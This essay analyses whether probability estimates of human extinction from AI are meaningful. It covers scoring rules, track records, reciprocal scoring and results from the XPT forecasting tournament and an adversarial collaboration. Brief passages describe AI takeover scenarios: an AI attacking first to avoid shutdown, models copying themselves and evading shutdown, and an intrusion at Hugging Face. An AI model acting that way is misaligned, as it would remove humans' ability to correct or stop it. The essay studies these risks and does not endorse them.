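They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its band, and measured how much the squared error grew. With only two bands, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average error grew by 31% for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters it became more than six times as large. With seven equal bands, like those in some American intelligence guidelines, the average increase was only 2% for everyone but 40% for superforecasters. (The 40% partly reflects how small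 their errors were to begin with, and the median increase was 10%.)

Vague words therefore lose the most information when the best forecasters use them. But the study doesn't confirm the claim about 23%, because superforecasters could reliably use about eleven bands on average, and 20% and 23% fall into the same band if all eleven are equal. The test was deliberately cautious, so finer distinctions might still contain information that it couldn't detect.

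The results for small probabilities are the most relevant to extinction. When superforecasters gave an event less than about a 14% chance, rounding to the middle of that band increased their error by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these forecasts slightly reduced the error at the median, which suggests that many people's very low and very high numbers were too extreme. An AI researcher who says 1% might resemble either group, and we don't know which unless somebody has scored her forecasts.

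The study also covers much nearer events. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show what happens over several years. The data also can't show much about tiny probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance has an error score only 0.0001 worse than someone who gave it one in a million. Friedman and colleagues also tried a logarithmic measure, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, but to use it they had to change every forecast of 0% to 1%.

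Extending the result to 2100 requires a further argument. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* suggests that this argument would explain why forecasters do well on near events and give some reason to think that distant events work in a similar way. The case against using words instead of numbers is easier to extend. In the seven-band scheme, "remote" covers everything up to 14%, so a person who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% and a person who puts the risk at one in a million would both call it "remote".

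### Hickman's forecasters

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She thinks numbers help people communicate, reason about events without obvious precedents, and stake their reputations on what they say.

She cites the nuclear-weapons analyst James Acton on the lack of precedents. He compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting an American presidential election with only the results from before 1804. Acton still thinks forecasting is worthwhile, because it makes people ask, for instance, how much the danger would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

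Hickman also values changes in a forecast. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The Metaculus figure would have helped a person trying to make sense of contradictory articles. But this is only one example, chosen after the event, and satellite photographs of troops near a border are much better evidence than anything available about extinction.

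Hickman is right that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the subject is so uncertain. Hickman is less fair when she reports that they call the risk "negligible", because they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, without claiming that it is.

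In her main example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person thinks there is a 1% chance of such an attack and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks the chance is 80% and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

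The second person's numbers are consistent. An 80% chance of ending up at 10.2% contributes 8.16 points to her overall estimate of 10%, so the 20% chance of no attack must contribute the other 1.84 points. Her estimate of the risk without an attack must therefore be 1.84 ÷ 0.2, or 9.2%.

The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, even if AI is perfectly safe when no attack happens. That is ten times her stated estimate. She has to raise the estimate, decide that the attack has at most a 0.1% chance, or accept that it would move her no higher than one in 10,000. (Hickman calls the change from one in a million to one in a thousand a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold.)

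This kind of mistake is easy to miss when probabilities are expressed in words. Nobody would notice a problem if someone said that extinction is extremely unlikely, that such an attack is unlikely, and that she would be considerably more worried after one. Carlsmith describes a real example, in which many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4. That is reasonable if the model surprised them, but people who already expect the next model to frighten them should be more worried now.

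The mistake also shows how easily people produce inconsistent numbers. Hickman works in forecasting, three people gave her feedback on the post, and she was using the example to show how numbers make disagreements clearer. Checking for consistency wouldn't have made the estimate accurate, since the first person could make her figures consistent in at least three ways. In a comment below the post, Hickman doubted that single numbers explain people's models of the world very well.

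An exchange from 2025 also supports both sides to some extent. A blogger named Liam published a post titled "My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why." Shapira then questioned him on Doom Debates, in an episode called *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. After nearly an hour, Liam changed some of the inputs to his calculation, which raised his estimate to 8%. Breaking the estimate into parts evidently gave them something specific to argue about. But an estimate that one conversation can more than double should not be stated to two decimal places.

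### Deciding without probabilities

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the Increments podcast, reject these probabilities altogether. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper's critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. In Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), Shapira defended the opposing Bayesian view, that people should express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives.

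In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani considers the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task in the coming century. Ord says he starts from the overall view of experts. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert, has read the literature, and puts the chance at 0.00001%. He says nobody learns anything from such an exchange, because anyone can defend any number this way.

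Masrani doesn't think a good forecasting record justifies judgement-based probabilities. If a forecaster is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure, we have learned something about her, but we could have learned the same thing from her answers to a pub quiz. A war between North and South Korea in the next ten years will either happen or not, so there is no true probability for her to match. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he adds that some events can't be known in advance even in principle, because they depend on knowledge people don't yet have. He thinks this applies to superintelligent AI but not to a volcanic eruption.

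Masrani would rather people made decisions by thinking of options, criticizing them as harshly as possible, and choosing the one that survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether he could work part-time, take leave or change whatever was making him unhappy, instead of weighing quitting against staying. Masrani came to support work on AI safety the same way. He used to think that doing nothing was fine, until Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky successfully criticized that position.

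The advice to look for new options is good, and people who concentrate on p(doom) can easily forget it. But criticism alone isn't enough to decide how much to spend. If the cases for AI safety research and pandemic research both survive every objection, a funder with $10 million still has to divide it, and will probably ask which danger is more likely. A funder who calls one danger "much more serious" is still making an estimate, but not stating it.

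Masrani's other objections would also rule out forecasts that work. Elections also depend on what people learn before they vote, yet forecasters predict them fairly well. An oil trader can benefit from a calibrated forecaster without believing that impeachment has a true probability. The comparison with a pub quiz is a stronger objection to forecasts of extinction, though perhaps not in the way Masrani intended. Few people would trust someone's opinion about a war because she knew how confident to be in her geography answers, so a forecaster's record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of her accuracy on another.

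### Giving a range

A forecaster who finds any single number too precise could say that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%. Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability* if she refuses to say which values within the range are more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring methods assume forecasters believe in a single value, though forecasters' actual beliefs often span a wide range.

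If she thought every value in the range equally likely, she could simply report the midpoint, about 5%. Friedman and colleagues point out that, for a yes-or-no event, the equally weighted range and its midpoint give the same expectation. An imprecise probability is different because she thinks she has no basis for choosing the midpoint over, say, 1%.

A range of probabilities works well when every value in it supports the same decision. Suppose a flood this year would cost a town $50 million, and a temporary barrier that would prevent the damage costs $1 million. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 2%, so engineers who disagree about whether it is 3% or 6% can still agree to buy it. If their range is 0.1% to 10%, however, they need another rule. Preparing for the highest figure lets whoever has the most alarming theory make the decision. They could use the midpoint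 instead, but that would reduce the range to a single number again.

Wide ranges are also hard to correct. A lower bound of exactly zero will stay at zero, because no ordinary evidence can raise the probability of something a person considers impossible. A forecaster who says "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, and nobody can learn from her forecast. Even the ends of a sensible range may look too exact, since choosing 0.1% over 0.2% as an endpoint is as hard to justify as a single estimate.

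### Stating confidence as well

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, recommend separating a probability from the confidence it deserves. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because careful research shows a close race, or because the analyst hasn't studied the election. Like Alexander, they accept that in standard decision theory this difference in confidence doesn't matter to somebody who has to act now. It matters more if the decision can wait, or if acting would harm people who are entitled to see the evidence. A jury, for example, shouldn't convict a man merely because people like him are usually guilty.

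Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate could change with more research in the time available. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Obama had asked for more intelligence in the autumn of 2010. By the spring, analysts had run out of ways to get it, and the people in the compound might leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the evidence was little better than before, but waiting no longer offered much benefit.

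President Bush faced the opposite situation in 2007. Analysts were almost certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so Bush had time to wait, and he decided not to attack. A single probability would have made the case for attacking the reactor look stronger than the case for the bin Laden raid.

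Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use such information by giving 223 national security professionals three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue. They varied the probability that the hostages were in the building and all three kinds of confidence. Each affected some of the officials' answers. For example, when analysts said more research was unlikely to change their view, disagreement among them raised support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public also distinguished between the three kinds. The experiments don't show that people made better decisions with the extra information, or that people judge their own confidence accurately.

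Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on evidence and on agreement. They don't give a verdict on the third kind of confidence, which is harder to judge, but they say that little evidence could change people's minds about extinction. If that is true, a government would gain little by waiting for better estimates. However, Liam's estimate more than doubled in an hour, and new AI agents keep providing evidence about whether companies can control them.

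An official who reads "10%" in a newspaper usually can't ask the forecaster for these details, though Alexander might say that anyone who wants them can ask. A forecaster who followed Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice might write that she puts the risk by 2100 at 2% and has little direct evidence. She could add that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and that two more years of experience with AI agents could move hers to 0.5% or 10%. An official would be unwise to use the 2% directly in a cost-benefit calculation, but the forecast would give her a good reason to pay for research during those two years.

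## Whether a track record can show skill at rare events

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have proved invaluable in forecasting politics. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no track record can show who is good at judging the risk of extinction from AI. One of their reasons is that a forecaster could exaggerate very small risks for years with almost no effect on her score.

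### Two ways to score a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability forecast against the outcome. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it rains and 0.2² = 0.04 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. She scores ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it rains and ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it stays dry, and scores closer to zero are better.

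Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes there is a 20% chance of rain and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she said 30% instead, it would be 0.17, which is worse.

The Brier and log scoring rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. When an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it one in a million gets almost exactly 1. Their log scores are much further apart, at −4.6 and −13.8. Anyone who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

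A forecaster's average Brier score depends mainly on questions that could easily go either way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events except how often they happen, but is moderately good at the other questions, scores about 0.1 and looks better, since lower Brier scores are better.

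### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score, so they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

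Their calculation leaves out the constants, but a rough normal approximation can restore them. If an event's true probability *p* is below 1%, F's expected advantage on the log score is *p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99). This averages about 0.0025 for *p* between 0 and 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, so F's average advantage over all the questions is 0.000025.

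Luck has a far larger effect than this. The log score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If F and G each answer *N* questions, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5/*N*). For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, F's advantage must be 1.645 times that figure, which requires *N* = 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025², or about 2 billion questions. With the Brier score, F's advantage is 0.00000033, and the same method gives about 2 trillion questions.

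But most of this luck comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, 99% of their forecasts would be identical and couldn't contribute to any difference in their scores. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compare earthquake models this way in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, calculating the average and variance of the difference between two scores on the same event. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, so F says 0.5% and G says 1%. F's log score is 0.005 better if the event doesn't happen and 0.69 worse if it does, which makes F 0.0015 better on average.

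Across all the questions, the variance of the difference is about 0.0000253, compared with 0.5 when F and G answered different questions. The number of questions needed is then 1.645² × 0.0000253 ÷ 0.000025², or about 110,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, F's advantage rises to 0.0025 and the variance to 0.00253, so the number needed falls to about 1,100.

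| Questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| They answer the same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| They answer the same questions, all about events below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The figures in the bottom row are the least exact, because the normal approximation works poorly when so few of the events would happen. A more exact calculation for the log score gives F about a 93% chance of winning after 1,100 questions.

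Even 110,000 questions would be far too many for a human tournament. The 888,328 forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied covered only 380 questions, and each question has only one outcome, however many people answer it. A test with 1,100 questions about unlikely events would be large but possible. The organisers would have to choose events that don't depend on one another, since a single financial crisis could settle hundreds of questions about bank failures.

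Exaggeration at the 1% level is detectable in principle. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, one forecaster gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If the first also gave 1% to 300 other unlikely events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to doubt her numbers, since the chance of that would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%, if they were right. Smaller exaggerations are much harder to detect. If a forecaster says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million, it would take about 30,000 events, none of which happened, to raise the same doubt.

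### When nothing happens

A short test has another problem if none of the events happen. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when scores cover only a rare kind of outcome and it never occurs, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Someone who says 0% to everything would beat both F and G.

Such people can get good Brier scores even when some of the events do happen. Serafini and colleagues show that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score, on average, than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Shortly before an earthquake struck the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, one estimate put the chance of a strong earthquake nearby at about one in 1,000. If that was right, a model that gave an earthquake no chance would have had a better expected Brier score than one that gave it three chances in 1,000. *The problem with the Brier score* gives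 a simpler case, in which the true chance is 10% and a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than one of 25%. It concludes that the score encourages very small and zero probabilities too much. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% should still say 10%, because the score is proper, but her expected score will be only slightly worse if she wrongly believes that a rare event can't happen.

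Forecasts of quantities are even harder to judge. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a mathematical result that no proper scoring rule can distinguish such forecasts by how they treat extremes. For example, two forecasts of next year's worst flood could have nearly the same expected score even though one allows for much more extreme floods. Testers can partly get around this by asking whether the water will rise above a particular height, but then they have to wait for enough high floods.

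A forecaster who passed a long test on floods, bank failures and coups might still be bad at judging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because forecasting elections is so unlike predicting aliens. A good record on rare events would be somewhat more relevant to extinction than a record on elections, since it would at least show that she doesn't say 1% whenever she means "hardly ever", but it wouldn't show that she understands how people might lose control of an AI system.

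### Reasons the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting has a similar problem, because many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risks as a priority. Election forecasters who were biased towards incumbents would discover the bias after a few elections, but extinction forecasters will have no results to correct theirs.

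Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of its 2022 tournament, the XPT, provide some evidence of selection. One quotes the tournament's report that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher estimates of the risk from AI. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion, but people who have studied a danger closely might also have good reasons to worry about it. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. He suggested testing this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields who would give up as much time to take part.

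Selection can also lower estimates. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it, so a survey of AI companies' staff would miss them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, so any survey of its employees since then has left him out. The suspicion that people use p(doom) as a badge doesn't show that estimates are too high either, because a sceptic can show loyalty to other sceptics by giving a very low number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure either effect.

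If exaggeration were the main reason for high estimates, one might expect better forecasters to give lower ones. A commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done very well in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did, though he admitted that the sample was tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no significant correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

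Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance loses almost nothing if it doesn't. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end.

That conclusion is wrong, for a reason given in their own footnote. Under a proper score, a forecaster with a range of estimates does best by reporting the mean of those estimates. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, which makes the mean 5%. Reporting 9.9% would worsen her expected log score by 0.016, and reporting 0.1% would worsen it by 0.148. The asymmetry is real, since going too low hurts her score about nine times as much, but she still does best by reporting 5%.

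Narayanan and Kapoor have a better point about how people read the result. If her range is 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, all equally likely, the mean is 2.2% but the median is only 0.1%. They think the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief", and a newspaper reader who saw 2.2% would probably overestimate how worried the forecaster was. But a government that has to act now still needs the mean, as the insurer of the cracked ships did.

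The infinitely bad score for wrongly giving an event a 0% chance can't deter forecasters when the event is extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate it. If scores could influence such forecasts at all, they would encourage people to say zero. Forecasters may still avoid very low numbers out of habit, having learned on sites such as Metaculus that these can badly damage their scores.

### Reasons they might be too low

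Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive and don't discuss them. One possible reason is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate too low, as Carlsmith warned. Another is that superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where predicting little change is usually right. A participant in the XPT thought the superforecasters were biased towards low estimates and the experts towards high ones. Researchers may also prefer not to believe that their own work is dangerous, or may worry about looking foolish if they say it is.

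Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave underestimates aside mainly because people are using high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom. They think those people bear the burden of proof and should have to answer concerns about exaggeration. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to justify restrictions.

This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make a case, and courts use a similar one when they require the prosecution to prove guilt. But the rule doesn't show that the risk is low, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. It also isn't obvious that the burden should fall only on people who want restrictions. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, because patients would bear the harm. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on everybody else could ask the same of them. Narayanan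 and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a related complaint, a reader of the essay asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

We can't wait until 2100 to learn whose forecasts about this century were right. *Reciprocal scoring* instead rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. The organisers divide them into separate teams and pay each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

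People could also converge on a lazy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if all three agree. They could win by all saying zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that doing it themselves would lead them to the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

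Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies, but they could measure accuracy only in the one without policy questions. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless describe the method as validated on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where they say it did as well as traditional scoring. In the study that measured accuracy, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate and clearly better than the third's. When Karger and colleagues scored people's whole ranges instead of their best guesses, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the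 panel.

In the Covid-19 study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 policies would save. Nobody could score these estimates, because nobody could observe how many people would have died both with and without each policy. The teams couldn't communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. That shows the rankings weren't random, but both teams may have read the same articles and made the same mistakes. Their top-ranked single policy was a three-week stay-at-home order, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though usually for less strict ones. The forecasters' median estimate of American deaths in 2021 without any new policy was about 110,000, but the actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

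After the tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was small on average. A forecaster has most reason to do this when she knows something the others don't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that someone on the other team will probably find the same information. But an engineer who has seen a confidential safety test at an AI company can't share it, so she would score better under this method by ignoring it.

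Reciprocal scoring is also poorly suited to forecasting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it depends on two conditions: effort must bring forecasters closer to the truth, and they must have no easier way to predict one another. They doubt that more effort helps much when there is so little evidence. Forecasters can also now predict one another easily, because the XPT used reciprocal scoring and published its medians. In a repeat of the tournament, a superforecaster could start from the published 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and adjust it slightly for recent news. The estimates would move closer together, and people might mistake this for growing knowledge.

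In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that careful people worry less, or that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think, so the result is weak evidence about the risk itself.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and using it to judge questions and explanations as well as probabilities. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge would save a massive number of lives in expectation, even if those gains helped only with planning one to five years ahead. But checking that claim requires estimating how likely the catastrophes are and how much the danger would fall if forecasts improved.

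### Asking about small probabilities

Asking better questions might improve forecasts of rare events, even though better scoring can't. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the XPT announcement in a personal capacity, called low-probability forecasting "very little studied". He was responding to the institute's survey in which asking for odds had lowered the public's estimates about a millionfold, and he expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that even a thousandfold drop in superforecasters' estimates from a change of wording would transform the results.

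The form for entering a forecast sometimes makes small probabilities hard to express. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes forecasters who couldn't give any range of case numbers a probability of zero, so they had to put some probability on nearly impossible outcomes, much as G does. Some questions also used a logarithmic scale, which made the forecasts very uncertain. By luck, this moved probability from small numbers of cases towards the much larger numbers that occurred. A format that exaggerates unlikely outcomes can therefore improve a forecast when people underestimate what is coming.

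After the XPT, the institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its five research aims. A reply, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggested asking people to compare risks or to complete the phrase "1-in-X". A forecaster might find it easier to judge which is more likely, extinction from AI or a large asteroid impact, than to choose between 0.01% and 0.001%. Comparisons still need at least one properly measured risk, and they can't help someone who has no idea which risk is larger.

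The reply also proposed giving more weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities well. The institute would first have to identify them, which would require something like the thousand-question test that could separate F from G. In its later post on the XPT's first resolved questions, the institute still described methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

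## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on extinction, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other dangers to humanity. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing, argued in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy on the questions it could check within a few years and used reciprocal scoring for later dates. It also gave prizes for reasoning that helped others, so participants could earn money by persuading people who disagreed with them.

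Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
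| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so another 29 might have produced a rather different median. The answers also varied enormously, which the medians don't show. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

The XPT's definition of extinction helped to keep the forecasts low. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would not count, because about eight million people would survive. One of the sceptics' main arguments was that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being switched off, and would need to succeed only once. Someone who accepted all the sceptics' logistical arguments could still expect AI to take permanent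 control of humanity without wiping it out, but the XPT's question does not cover that outcome.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Despite their low estimates, they still treated AI as a priority. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on these dangers.

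Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on when they expected AGI. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and a median of 0.225% without that condition. A person who held both beliefs would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, since a higher chance would by itself add more than 0.225% to the total risk. A group's medians don't have to be consistent in this way. Still, anyone who shared the superforecasters' view of the danger but expected AGI soon should have reported a figure several times higher than theirs.

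*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Several participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his reasoning in the meantime. His dozen team-mates mostly had anonymous usernames. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If these participants are right, a better conversation might have produced more agreement.

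### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for what it calls an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly converged.

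They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The concerned group expected to learn more from this question than from any other. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate too, from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the expected rise was about 0.009 percentage points. Even the best crux would probably close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

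This is discouraging for anyone who hopes events will soon settle the argument, although the calculation describes what people expected, not what would follow if the sceptics were wrong. The METR question was about events like the intrusion at Hugging Face. But breaking into a server is easier than staying on it while engineers try to remove you, so a sceptic could fairly say the intrusion did not meet the question's condition.

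The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. The groups may have disagreed mainly about timing, though part of their agreement may be because the thousand-year question counted more kinds of disaster, including some in which half of humanity survives.

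The institute considered four explanations for the dispute. It rejected two: that participants hadn't engaged with each other, and that they had different expectations for the next few years, because the cruxes explained so little of the disagreement. The remaining explanations were different expectations about the more distant future and different worldviews, such as beliefs about how well governments and societies respond to danger. The XPT had also suggested this, since the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 short-run questions, and those who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war.

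If the dispute were only about AI, there would be little reason for opinions about AI and pandemics to go together. But they might also go together because people use small probabilities differently. One person might write 1% for anything she thinks very unlikely, while another writes 0.01%, and the first would look more worried about every danger even if they saw the world the same way. "Worldview" is also partly a name for whatever the testable explanations failed to explain. Either way, an official who chose one of these groups to advise her would be choosing its general beliefs about society along with its AI forecast.

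### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants had given the actual results these probabilities:

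| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four results weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, which would be valid only if the results were independent, gives about 65 to 1.

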